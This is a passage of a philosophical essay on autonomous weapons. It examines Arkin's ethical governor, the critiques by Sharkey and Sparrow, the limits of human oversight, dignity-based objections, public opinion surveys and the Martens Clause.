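Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" because it depends on other systems to identify targets, and in 2012 those systems did not exist. He adds that it has no method for working out what the law requires in an unfamiliar situation or for resolving a conflict between two legal rules.

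Sharkey also objects to the vocabulary. In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after what they hoped it would do. A programmer who labels a routine UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. Sharkey's example is "guilt" in Arkin's design, which is a single number that goes up each time a person reports that the robot has done something wrong. If the number exceeds a limit fixed in advance, the robot can no longer take any lethal action.

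Sharkey compares this to a thermostat. Suppose the owner of a care home lets elderly residents freeze to save money, and a court makes him install a thermostat locked at a safe temperature. The people who ordered it have acted ethically, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical. He proposes that engineers call Arkin's variable a "weapons disabler" instead. His point is fair, and it matters if politicians hear that robots feel remorse. The variable may still be a useful safety device, though. A weapon that shuts down after several reported mistakes is better than one that carries on, even if it doesn't protect the first few victims.

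Sparrow's objection would apply even if the sensors were perfect. The governor treats ethics as a set of clear rules, ranked by priority in case they clash. Sparrow replies that nobody has such a set. Moral philosophers try to systematise the judgements that sensible, well-informed people make about particular cases, but they have produced only sketches. That is why they still argue about whether those judgements are mainly about consequences, duties or character.

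Choosing one of the sketches would not help much, because the machine would still have to make difficult judgements to apply the theory. A machine that followed a consequentialist theory would have to predict the effects of its actions, decide how far into the future to look, and compare the value of the possible results. One that followed Kant, who based morality on principles that everyone could act on, would have to recognise which principles applied and settle any conflict between them. Sparrow gives the example of murder. Whether an intentional killing is murder depends on whether there is a war, who the two people are, whether one was defending himself, and whether a court had passed a fair sentence. A program would have to apply ideas such as intention, legitimacy and justice before it could apply a rule against murder. Some philosophers go further and hold that no set of rules could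 ever capture morality, which would make the objection one of principle.

Arkin has a good answer to part of this. He aims only at compliance with the law of war, and he writes that this doesn't require engineers to reproduce "the full moral faculties of humans." A weapon doesn't need to understand why hospitals matter in order to never fire at one. The answer works for rules with definite content, such as a ban on attacks inside a marked zone. It works less well for rules that require "feasible" precautions and forbid "excessive" harm, because lawmakers deliberately left those words for people to interpret in each case.

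### The limits of asking a person

One proposed remedy is to let the machine handle simple cases and refer the rest to a person. Arkin has suggested that an operator could follow the robot's reasoning and step in before it did anything wrong. Other writers have proposed that the robot contact an operator whenever its programming cannot resolve a situation.

Sparrow thinks neither version works. The machine must recognise that a case is difficult before it can refer it, and he argues that this takes as much ethical understanding as deciding the case. If people cannot trust a machine's judgements, they also cannot rely on it to identify which ones are unreliable.

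This is too strong as a general claim. A junior doctor often knows that a patient needs a specialist without knowing what the specialist will say. Software can also estimate how certain its output is, and Arkin's governor forbids firing when that certainty is too low. But the estimate covers only the question the software was built to answer. Suppose the drone above the village compound identifies a man as carrying a rifle, with 99% certainty. He could be a fighter or a householder with a gun, and unless the designers thought of that question, the drone will attack without referring the decision to anyone. So Sparrow is right about the most dangerous cases, where the software cannot detect that there is a question.

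Sparrow's other objection is that a weapon that relies on human help loses what armies wanted from it. Waiting for an answer takes away its speed, and it cannot get an answer at all where an enemy is jamming the radio. He would call such a weapon semi-autonomous at most.

An army could accept this drawback and program its weapons to request permission to fire when they have a link to an operator, and to hold fire when they do not. The weapons would still be useful because they could search for targets without a pilot, and one operator could oversee several of them. However, they would lose some battles decided by speed, and a losing commander would be tempted to switch the restriction off.

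A person nominally in charge may not add much protection, either. Human Rights Watch observed in 2012 that an operator may have no time to stop an attack, or may be watching dozens of aircraft at once. Asaro thinks a badly trained person who presses a button to approve each target in a stream may be no better than an automaton. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that people tend to defer to a computer's output even when it is wrong. Operators may have time to think if machines refer only a few cases to them, but with hundreds they will probably start to agree with whatever the machine proposes.

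### Surprises, tricks and shared faults

Even if engineers solved these problems for every situation they could think of, war would still produce others. Asaro quotes a warning published in 2011 by Paul Scharre, then a policy official at the Pentagon. Scharre expected autonomous weapons to encounter jammed communications, malfunctions, hackers, civilians and adaptive enemies, and he wrote that even fairly sophisticated programs can fail in situations their designers did not plan for. A soldier can use common sense in a strange situation, but Scharre thought machines had much less of it.

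Testing reduces this danger but cannot remove it. Human Rights Watch explains in a 2026 briefing that formal methods, which verify a system mathematically, are hard to apply to AI that works with probabilities, so engineers depend on simulations and trials that sample only some of the conditions a weapon will meet. Failures are also hard to predict when nobody can explain how a system gets from its input to its output, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. The briefing covers software that helps people choose targets, not autonomous weapons, but its points about testing apply at least as strongly to a weapon that fires with nobody there to notice a mistake.

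Enemies make the problem harder because they look for ways to make the machines fail. The political scientist Armin Krishnan, quoted in *Losing Humanity*, expected insurgents to trick robots by hiding their weapons or exploiting the robots' habits. Sharkey pointed out that British teenagers had beaten surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. He also asked how anyone could fully test a system against "adaptive, unpredictable enemies", and thought it would be impossible to predict what would happen when two machines with unknown programs met. Asaro compares such an encounter to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones share index. Share prices largely recovered the same afternoon, but nobody could reverse an exchange of missiles.

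Soldiers also fall for tricks, and armies have always used disguise and ambush, but soldiers differ from one another. A thousand drones may run the same program, so a trick or fault that affects one may affect them all. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists failures "cascading at machine speed" among the military worries about these weapons.

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking an irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher. If the errors are independent, the expected number of mistakes is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. Now suppose the 1% is instead the chance that a flaw in the drones' shared software causes all of them to make the mistake. The expected number of mistakes is still 1, but there is a 1% chance of 100 mistakes at once. An army that compared only the averages would miss this difference.

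Human errors are not fully independent either, since a bad order or a shared hatred can corrupt a whole unit. Shared software also has one advantage over soldiers, which is that once engineers find a flaw, they can correct every copy with a single update, provided they can reach the weapons.

Better AI would help most with unfamiliar conditions, because a system with something close to common sense would have more knowledge to draw on. It would help less against deception, because the enemy will have better AI too and can use it to search for weaknesses. Shared faults would become rarer, but each one would still affect every copy of the system. To limit the damage, an army would have to run different software in different weapons or send out fewer weapons at a time.

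### Impossible, or only difficult

Arkin's reply to the whole case is that saying these systems cannot work "does not make it true". If it did, he writes, nobody would have supersonic aircraft, submarines or self-driving cars. Arkin (2015) adds that any fellow researchers who believe machines can never outperform soldiers even in narrow missions, where people are often at their worst, are saying that artificial intelligence in general is unattainable.

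His list of inventions includes only the ones that worked, so it can't show that this one will. But he is right that the critics have not proved it impossible, and the more careful of them do not claim to. Sharkey suspects that human-level discrimination may be beyond any computer, though he allows in a footnote that some unforeseen "black swan" event could change his mind. He is firmer that nobody should rely on such a breakthrough when lives are at stake. Human Rights Watch has become a little more cautious. In 2012 it wrote that the weapons "inherently lack" the human qualities they would need. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it accepts that machines will get better at processing complex information but still finds it "implausible" that they could ever do everything the law requires.

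Sparrow's version of the objection is conditional, because he finds it hard to imagine a computer making these judgements "short of" human-level general intelligence. In 2016 the objection looked likely to hold for a long time. Human-level AI now seems much closer. If it arrives, most of what Sparrow wrote about context and proportionality will no longer count against machines that have it, though small drones with cheap processors may still lack it.

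The prospect of better autonomous weapons also does not justify using worse ones now. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots warned that, according to a growing number of reports, armies were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The objection applies to any current weapon that cannot tell a fighter from a civilian.

Some of Arkin's critics question instead whether better machines would improve how wars are fought. He wants robots to fight beside soldiers, so there would still be angry and frightened soldiers on the battlefield, and the machines might create new moral difficulties for them. Sharkey would rather spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails and training them better. Asaro would spend it on technology that improves human decisions. The brigade that Warner and colleagues studied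 gives some support to the case for training, and an army could also train its soldiers better while using robots.

Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, calls the fear of mistaken identity "a mere technical issue". He repeats Arkin's point that a robot has no need to protect itself, which is a strong point when the robot registers its own uncertainty. Wood then argues that the case for making robots lethal weakens as they improve. If robots really can aim so well and take such risks, he says, they have little need to kill anyone, and the law forbids unnecessary suffering.

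Sparrow makes the critics' largest concession, which concerns where the weapons are used. He says that existing systems can already reliably tell submarines, military aircraft, heavy guns and tanks from civilian objects, and that the claim that machines will never manage it "simply looks false". A commander can also remove much of the need for judgement by drawing a boundary around an area, warning civilians to leave, and making sure that any military object inside it would be worth destroying. This resolves most of the distinction and proportionality problems before launch, so the machine only has to recognise tanks.

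Sparrow admits that clearing an area by warning civilians to leave is more controversial than fighting where there were never any civilians. Some will be too old, ill or frightened to leave. A boundary also doesn't protect the wounded. He thinks surrender beacons would be more practical for ships and vehicles than for individual soldiers. Even so, he concludes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

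This brings him close to Arkin, though they still disagree about which settings are narrow enough. Arkin's list of suitable missions includes clearing rooms. But who is in an area matters more than its size, and even a small room may contain a family, a man surrendering and another who is wounded. A robot that cleared rooms would therefore face nearly every problem in Sparrow's paper.

### Systems that learn from examples

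Most of these arguments were made between 2012 and 2016, and several assume that a programmer would have to write the rules. Wood, Robbins and colleagues describe how military decision-support software has since moved from hand-written rules to training on large amounts of data. They also warn that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another.

Machine learning most clearly undermines Sharkey's point about definitions. He compared programming to writing a knitting pattern, in which every step must be explicit, and objected that nobody could write the pattern for "civilian". A system that learns from examples does not need an explicit definition. Software recognises cats very well, for example, although nobody can write down a complete definition of a cat.

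Sparrow's criticism of the governor has also weakened somewhat. He said that a machine would have to replicate moral intuitions that are complex, dependent on context and poorly understood, but learning from examples is a promising way to copy a skill that nobody can put into rules. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known program could weigh incompatible legal arguments and draw insight from them. Language models can now imitate this at least passably, and American forces have reportedly used one to help identify targets.

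To train a system to recognise fighters, an army needs thousands of cases in which it knows who was a fighter, but after a strike often nobody finds out. If the army records every dead man as an insurgent, the system will learn to do the same. Human Rights Watch reports that some existing tools treat characteristics shared by known targets as signs that other people are targets too. Others track mobile phones, although phone data cannot establish with certainty who is carrying the phone. For proportionality, the only examples to train on are commanders' past decisions, so the machine would learn their habits, including the bad ones. Data about men who lie wounded and silent will be scarce, because few people were in a position to record them.

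An engineer can also read a hand-written rule and see what it forbids, whereas a trained network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Much of the objection about rules therefore does not apply to learned systems, but the objection about unpredictability applies more strongly. An army can combine the two methods by constraining a learned system with fixed prohibitions, as Arkin's design would allow. A prohibition on firing outside certain coordinates would hold whatever the learned part got wrong, but a prohibition on firing at civilians would work only if the learned part had labelled them correctly.

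## The case that killing by machine disrespects the person killed

Suppose engineers solved all these problems, and a drone over the village compound killed only the mortar team in a legal strike, sparing the family in the kitchen. Many critics would still object on behalf of the fighters. They think a commander wrongs even people whom a soldier could lawfully shoot by letting a machine choose to kill them.

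Better software would not remove this objection, which is why *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* advises campaigners to build their case on human dignity. But the critics have to explain what the wrong is, and they have found that difficult.

### Dying by a process that cannot grasp a life

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations and became the best-known advocate of the dignity argument. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he argues that machines should not select human targets even if they would save many lives. In his view, the right to life protects a life with dignity, not just biological survival, and an enemy fighter who may lawfully be attacked keeps his right to dignity. Some governments have made similar arguments in the Geneva talks, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems*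 (2018).

Heyns's central objection is that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so cannot know what it means to take a life. Killing by drone therefore treats a person as an object to remove.

Heyns also thinks that dignity entitles people to be treated as individuals, whereas a programmer decides in advance, and in the abstract, what sort of person will die. He compares this to a law that automatically imposes the death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria. Human rights bodies reject such laws because a judge must be free to consider the particular case. He also compares it to a German law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. The country's Constitutional Court struck down that law in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board.

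Heyns's last point is that a human attacker can show mercy. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. When a soldier attacks, the law must permit the killing and a person must also judge that it is warranted. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but he thinks even the hope of mercy matters.

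Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about courts. He understands due process as the right to have a person consider whether a rule fits the case, and he would not accept an automated judge however accurate it was. He applies the same principle to war, arguing that a commander can delegate the authority to kill to a subordinate, who is another responsible human being, but not to a machine. He would hold to this even if software became measurably better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians.

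The legal comparisons are weak because the mortar team differs from the people in both cases. A condemned prisoner is in custody and harmless, so the judge has time to reflect, and the passengers on the hijacked airliner had done nothing to lose their protection. The law of war generally lets soldiers kill enemy combatants because of the side they fight for, without weighing what each one deserves. If dignity required individual consideration, most killing in war would violate it, whether a human or a machine did it.

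Heyns does not demand that much. He wants "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but he can imagine limiting a person's role to programming the weapon, provided that someone has real power to override it. The man in the yard could then die because a supervisor watched and did nothing. Asaro is stricter and requires an informed human decision in each use of force.

The point about mercy is stronger. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) turns it into an argument that does not depend on dignity. Soldiers have often refused to fire even under orders, but once an autonomous weapon has selected its victim, it will carry out its program. Enemy combatants have no right to mercy, so the weapon does not violate their rights. Leveringhaus still thinks that something valuable is lost, and that advocates must show large humanitarian gains to make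 up for it. The loss of mercy therefore counts against autonomous weapons but can be outweighed. How much it counts depends on how often soldiers show mercy, and they can also be cruel without being ordered to.

Heyns extends his argument to the people who send the weapons, because the killing is done in their name without any of them making a moral choice. *Crimes of dispassion* similarly argues that machine killing dehumanises both the targets and those who use it, as official approval and routine wear down moral restraint. This is partly a prediction about how soldiers will change, and it could be wrong. Remotely piloted drones may have some of the same effect.

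### Nagel's principle and Sparrow's argument

Sparrow also thinks that killing by machine is disrespectful, but he tries to derive this from an account of why the law of war protects anyone. He takes the account from *War and Massacre*, a 1972 article by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

Nagel wants to explain why some acts in war seem wrong however much good they would do. He sees fighting as a relation between persons, so he thinks hostile treatment of someone must be justified by something about that person. Whatever we do to another person intentionally, he writes, must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object.

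In Nagel's main example, a soldier fires a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at him. Nagel holds that this treats the man as a human being, though he admits that may seem paradoxical, because the soldier is responding directly to the threat the man poses. If the soldier instead shot the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, and captured the man while he was distracted, he would be using the family as a means, and shooting them would have nothing to do with the threat.

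Nagel tentatively suggests asking whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet can tell his enemy, "It's either you or me." Nobody could justify the bombing of Hiroshima to its victims by saying they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender. The principle also restricts what soldiers may do to each other. Nagel condemns flamethrowers and napalm because they harm the man far more than is needed to stop him as a soldier.

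Sparrow's argument can be set out in five steps.

1. The rules about whom soldiers may attack rest on respect for persons, and not only on the number of lives the rules save.
2. Respect requires a relationship between attacker and target. The attacker must acknowledge the other as a person and act on whatever makes him a legitimate target.
3. A machine that falls short of full moral agency cannot take part in such a relationship.
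4. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, the machine does the killing, and no human being decides whether that person will live or die.
5. The relationship is therefore missing, and the attack disrespects the person killed even if he was a lawful target.

A strict consequentialist will reject the first step. The second requires less than it seems to. Nagel's soldier knows only that the man is throwing grenades, so respect cannot require knowing who someone is. A drone that attacked only people firing mortars would also be responding only to the threat they posed. In that respect it would come closer to Nagel's ideal than a pilot dropping napalm. But the drone has no attitude to the people it attacks. Whether that matters depends on whether a person behind the drone can supply the attitude, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth step.

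### Who does the killing

The fourth step is false if the machine is only a tool. The philosopher Michael Robillard makes the fullest case for that view in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He was mainly attacking the idea of a responsibility gap, but his argument counts just as much against Sparrow's.

Robillard thinks there are only two possibilities. Either a weapon is a moral agent or it is not.

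If it is not, its software is a set of procedures that people designed, approved and switched on. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), a summary of his argument, Robillard says it makes no moral difference whether such procedures exist as computer code or as "an office building full of workers". When the drone kills the man in the yard, people have killed him with a complicated instrument, and they can have whatever attitude to him Nagel's principle requires.

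If the weapon is an agent, it can be responsible for what it does, and presumably it can respect its victims or fail to, as a soldier can. It might also have rights, in which case an army could wrong it by making it fight. Sparrow's argument fails in this case too, because the killer is someone who can stand in a relationship with the victim. Robillard thinks there is no coherent middle case in which a machine makes real decisions but cannot be responsible for them.

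Leveringhaus supports the tool view by arguing that a programmer who tells a weapon to destroy enemy combatants has decided that combatants will die, and the machine only selects which ones to attack. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) likewise describes such weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made.

Sparrow concedes much of this, accepting that at least some of the weapons now being designed will have no agency and that his strongest argument does not apply to them. But he points out that the more advocates praise machines for making complex decisions without human help, the harder it is to believe that the commander's intention passes through the machine to the victim. He suspects that a machine could have enough agency to break this connection but not enough to be a moral agent.

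Robillard's two possibilities do seem too few. A guard dog is not morally responsible for what it does, but it is not an instrument like a rifle either, because it notices things and reacts in ways its handler may not foresee. But the example doesn't rescue Sparrow's fourth step. If a handler releases a dog into a yard to kill whoever it finds there, people would say that the handler killed them, even though the dog has partial agency. Many people would still feel that setting dogs on a man is a degrading way to kill him. That feeling concerns the means of killing, as does Sparrow's fallback argument.

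### A cruise missile, a landmine and a Hellfire

Sparrow tests the strong form of his argument on weapons armies already use. In his example, a missile officer fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. The officer ought to have good grounds for thinking the people there are legitimate targets, but is very unlikely to know who they are. Sparrow sees no reason why the officer could not still respect them in Nagel's sense.

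The people at the missile's coordinates are particular people, even if the officer cannot name them, but whom a drone will kill may not be settled until its software selects someone. A landmine is like the drone in this respect, because it kills whoever happens to step on it. If the soldier who lays a mine can have the required relationship with its eventual victim, so can the commander who launches a drone.

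The comparison may also be a reason to object to mines. Sparrow notes that people often feel uneasy about killing strangers from far away, and perhaps especially about landmines. A treaty already bans mines designed to kill people. Asaro lists mines among the forerunners of autonomous weapons, and his demand for a human decision in each use of force seems to rule them out too. It would allow the cruise missile, because a person decided on that strike. This position is consistent, but it means his objection has little to do with artificial intelligence, since it also applies to a weapon triggered by a tripwire.

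Shelling is a harder case for the critics, because few people except pacifists think it wrong in itself. Leveringhaus observes that when a mortar operator fires at enemy positions, it may be chance that one soldier dies and the man beside him lives. He doubts that a machine's choice between them is any worse. A critic might answer that the mortar operator at least knows what it is to be alive and afraid of dying. Leveringhaus replies that NATO pilots in the Kosovo war bombed given coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. He finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking about the value of human life.

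Several philosophers have concluded that death by shelling is no more dignified than death by robot. They include Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, and Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*. Lim adds that critics who merely assert a threat to dignity assume what they need to prove. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* states that critics need to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with human dignity. Critics have not agreed on one. Amanda Sharkey (2018) opposes these weapons but advises against relying on dignity alone, because other weapons compromise it too. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that a precise machine that killed at once might be better than weapons that left soldiers to die slowly.

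This reply works against the claim, which Heyns sometimes makes, that a machine makes the death itself worse. It works less well against Nagel's principle, which concerns the attacker's attitude, because two people can die of identical bullet wounds when one was murdered and the other was killed in a lawful battle. But artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, so a critic who objects to robots on that ground has to object to artillery too.

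Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does. This leaves out the possibility that some are more disrespectful than others. Shelling could be disrespectful and autonomous killing somewhat more so, and a government could reasonably refuse to use methods more disrespectful than shelling. That would be a reason for caution, but it would not show that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves.

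In a third comparison, defenders of autonomous weapons imagine a helicopter pilot, a remote drone pilot and a robot each firing the same Hellfire missile at the same man. They argue that because his wounds would be identical, it cannot matter which one fired.

Sparrow uses the tool view to answer them. If the robot is only the commander's tool, the commander's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile it carries. An officer who launches a robot therefore uses a different means of killing from a pilot who launches a Hellfire, and one means could be disrespectful when the other is not. This answer shows that identical deaths can result from different acts, but it gives no reason to think that the robot is the disrespectful means.

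### Corpses, vermin and convention

Sparrow finds that reason in the treatment of the dead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime. Sparrow thinks it is wrong because it expresses contempt. Which acts express contempt depends partly on custom. Some peoples burn their dead and others bury them, and each may find the other's practice shocking. But the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental than any of these customs, and people are much less likely to give it up.

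He argues that the same is true of killing by robot. Most people, he says, already feel that sending a robot to kill human beings treats them "like vermin". He cites a 2013 American survey that found high levels of hostility to the idea. If that is the common understanding, a commander who sends a robot expresses contempt for the enemy, whatever the commander privately feels. The commander and the victim then have the relationship that Nagel requires, but it is one of disrespect.

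Sparrow admits that this is a much weaker foundation than critics would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty that bans the weapons as evil in themselves. He compares the campaign for such a treaty to the campaign against chemical weapons in the early twentieth century. He also sees no need to wait to see how well the robots perform, because he thinks the wrong lies in using them rather than in their effects.

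The argument is vulnerable because conventions change. Sparrow accepts in a note that the public may get used to killer robots, as it did to artillery and submarines, and that his argument would then no longer hold. He thinks outrage is more likely to grow, because people have social and psychological reasons to preserve the distinction between "us" and "them". But if he is wrong, the objection could disappear without any improvement in the machines. It is an in-principle objection only in the sense that better performance does not remove it. It also gives an advantage to governments that act first, since using robots often enough helps weaken the convention against them, and supporters of a ban can fairly take this as a reason to act quickly.

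Disgust can also mislead. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus worries that such statements rest on a "Yuck factor". People can be disgusted by harmless things and feel nothing about serious wrongs. Many were once disgusted by interracial marriage, for example, and their disgust was no evidence that it was wrong.

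Sparrow has a partial answer, because he thinks revulsion helps give an act its meaning, as custom gives meaning to spitting on a grave, rather than detecting some hidden wrong. But opponents of mixed marriage also shared an understanding that such marriages insulted their community, and that did not make the marriages wrong. A shared feeling counts only if it expresses respect that people are really owed. Revulsion at spitting on a grave plainly does, but whether revulsion at killing by robots does depends on why people object. If they see contempt in such killing, their revulsion supports Sparrow. If they simply expect robots to shoot the wrong people, they are judging the robots' performance, and their revulsion should fade if the robots prove accurate.

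The person targeted by the drone is the one who may be insulted, so opinion where that person lives should matter at least as much as opinion in the country that sent the drone. Heyns expects the indignity to be worse if rich countries use robots against poor ones, and he urges African governments to help decide what a dignified life means.

Even a real convention might not carry much weight. If robots would halve the number of civilians killed in a war, it would be hard to tell the families of those who would otherwise die that a custom about respecting enemy fighters mattered more, especially since people can revise customs. Nagel's principle would be harder to outweigh, because he thinks breaking it is never justified, even when a person has no choice but to do something terrible. Sparrow's fallback argument uses Nagel's idea of respect, but it is unclear whether it can also treat respect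 as an absolute requirement.

### What people say when asked

Opinion surveys have become part of the moral argument because Sparrow's fallback depends on what people think. In the best-known early poll, conducted in December 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Ipsos found that 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. Opponents could give more than one reason. About two-thirds said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said that the weapons would be unaccountable. The first reason is close to what Sparrow needs, although it doesn't mention respect for the victim.

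That poll is now old, and it asked about only one kind of weapon. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) compared several military uses of AI. For their study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the answers.

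Each participant judged six uses of AI, three with lethal force and three without. Within each group, the AI either supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted entirely on its own. The researchers also asked participants whether they thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions, how they saw the benefits and risks of AI in general, and how willing they were to see countries use military force.

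Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. This is good evidence that people see the weapons Sparrow wants to ban as different, and not only in Western democracies. But ranking last of six does not prove that most people reject them. The researchers describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive", with unease concentrated on fully autonomous killing.

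Their explanation of the answers gives Sparrow less support. As he would expect, moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was linked to people's views of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it had little to do with their views of military AI as a whole. The strongest predictor of overall support was a belief that AI is generally beneficial, followed by a hawkish attitude to foreign policy. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some of them may think their country needs military AI because AI is dangerous.

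The survey measured attitudes only once, so it cannot show whether they will change. But if people judge military AI partly by their everyday experience of AI, the convention may weaken as useful AI becomes more familiar. None of the nine countries is in Africa or the Middle East, so the survey also leaves out many of the people most likely to have armed drones overhead.

Researchers can test more directly what the opposition depends on by changing one detail of a scenario and seeing whether people's answers change. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz reported two such experiments with Americans. Participants were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. He concluded that earlier surveys, which gave no context for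 the weapons, had exaggerated how firm the opposition was.

In survey experiments published since 2022, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether they believed the weapons would make more or fewer mistakes than ones with a human operator. They found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. Jungherr and his co-authors also cite work from 2026 by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, which found that some opponents object out of moral conviction to machines making life-and-death decisions, while others object only because of the results they expect.

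At least part of the public revulsion is therefore about how well the weapons perform, and Sparrow cannot count that part as evidence of disrespect. But the experiments do not show that the rest is unimportant. People who accept a more accurate robot may never have thought its use disrespectful, or they may still think so but have decided that saving lives matters more. To find out which, researchers would have to ask those who changed their minds whether they still felt something was wrong.

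### The Martens Clause

Public opinion may also have some legal force through the Martens Clause. Under this clause, soldiers and civilians in situations that no treaty covers still have the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments could not agree on rules for every situation, and it now also appears in Additional Protocol I.

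Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* relies on the Martens Clause, and Sparrow names the clause as a possible legal basis for a ban. Heyns connects the clause's reference to humanity with Asaro's claim that the law of war already requires a human to make the decision to kill.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On the most cautious reading, it only prevents a government from arguing that anything not forbidden by treaty is allowed, since customary law still applies. On a somewhat stronger reading, courts should consider humanity and public conscience when they interpret an unclear rule. On the most ambitious reading, public conscience is a source of law in its own right, and a weapon that offends it is illegal even without a treaty.

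Only the ambitious reading of the clause would outlaw autonomous weapons immediately, and that reading has little support in practice. The International Court of Justice considered the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which have horrified the public for much longer than autonomous weapons have. The court called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find that it banned nuclear weapons. The court also could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence.

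Opponents of autonomous weapons would also have to prove what the public conscience is. "Conscience" suggests a settled moral judgement, but a survey records quick answers to a question that many people have never considered. In Horowitz's experiments, which he ran partly to test this use of the clause, answers changed when American troops were in danger, so they are weak evidence of a settled judgement. The low support for fully autonomous killing in all nine countries is stronger evidence, because those countries have very different governments and interests.

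The clause is more useful to people arguing for a new treaty. They can cite it against any government that treats the lack of a specific ban as permission, and they can present public unease as something the law already requires governments to take seriously. Governments would still have to agree on the ban.

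## The case that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons

Sparrow's fallback argument depends on how people feel about robots, and feelings can change. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) sought objections that don't depend on such feelings, and offered two. The codifiability objection is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The right-reasons objection is that anyone who kills in war should do it for the right reasons, and even a machine that never made a mistake would not be acting for reasons.

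Strawser is a surprising critic, given his principle of unnecessary risk. He and his co-authors thought that most existing objections would stop applying as the technology improved, or would also rule out useful machines such as driverless cars. They had in mind weapons that were good at choosing targets but could do little else, and could not play chess or pass for a person in conversation. That limit matters now that some machines can do both.

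### Why rules might not be enough

The codifiability objection has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify that judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The first premise comes from traditional programming, in which programmers gave a computer instructions to carry out step by step. The second comes mainly from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that the best generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part". However carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. A rule against firing at anyone with raised arms, for example, would protect a man who is surrendering, but also one who is signalling to a mortar team. An exception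 for signalling would soon need exceptions of its own. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that moral judgement always depends on the particular case and that general principles play no part in it.

Like Sparrow, Purves and his co-authors add that even people who believe in moral principles need judgement to apply them. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several basic duties, said that when these conflict a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion. Purves and his co-authors leave open what this judgement consists of. They say it might be consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they deny that a programmed computer could have any of these.

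Machine learning has badly weakened the first premise, as it did Sharkey's argument about definitions. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about the paper, made this point at the time. Defenders of the objection might reply that a trained network is still a program, and so a kind of code, but this reply depends on what "codify" means. If it means writing principles that a person could state and use, a machine can learn without them. If it means running any program, McDowell's argument doesn't support the second premise, because he was writing about rules that people might draw up, not billions of numbers adjusted to fit examples.

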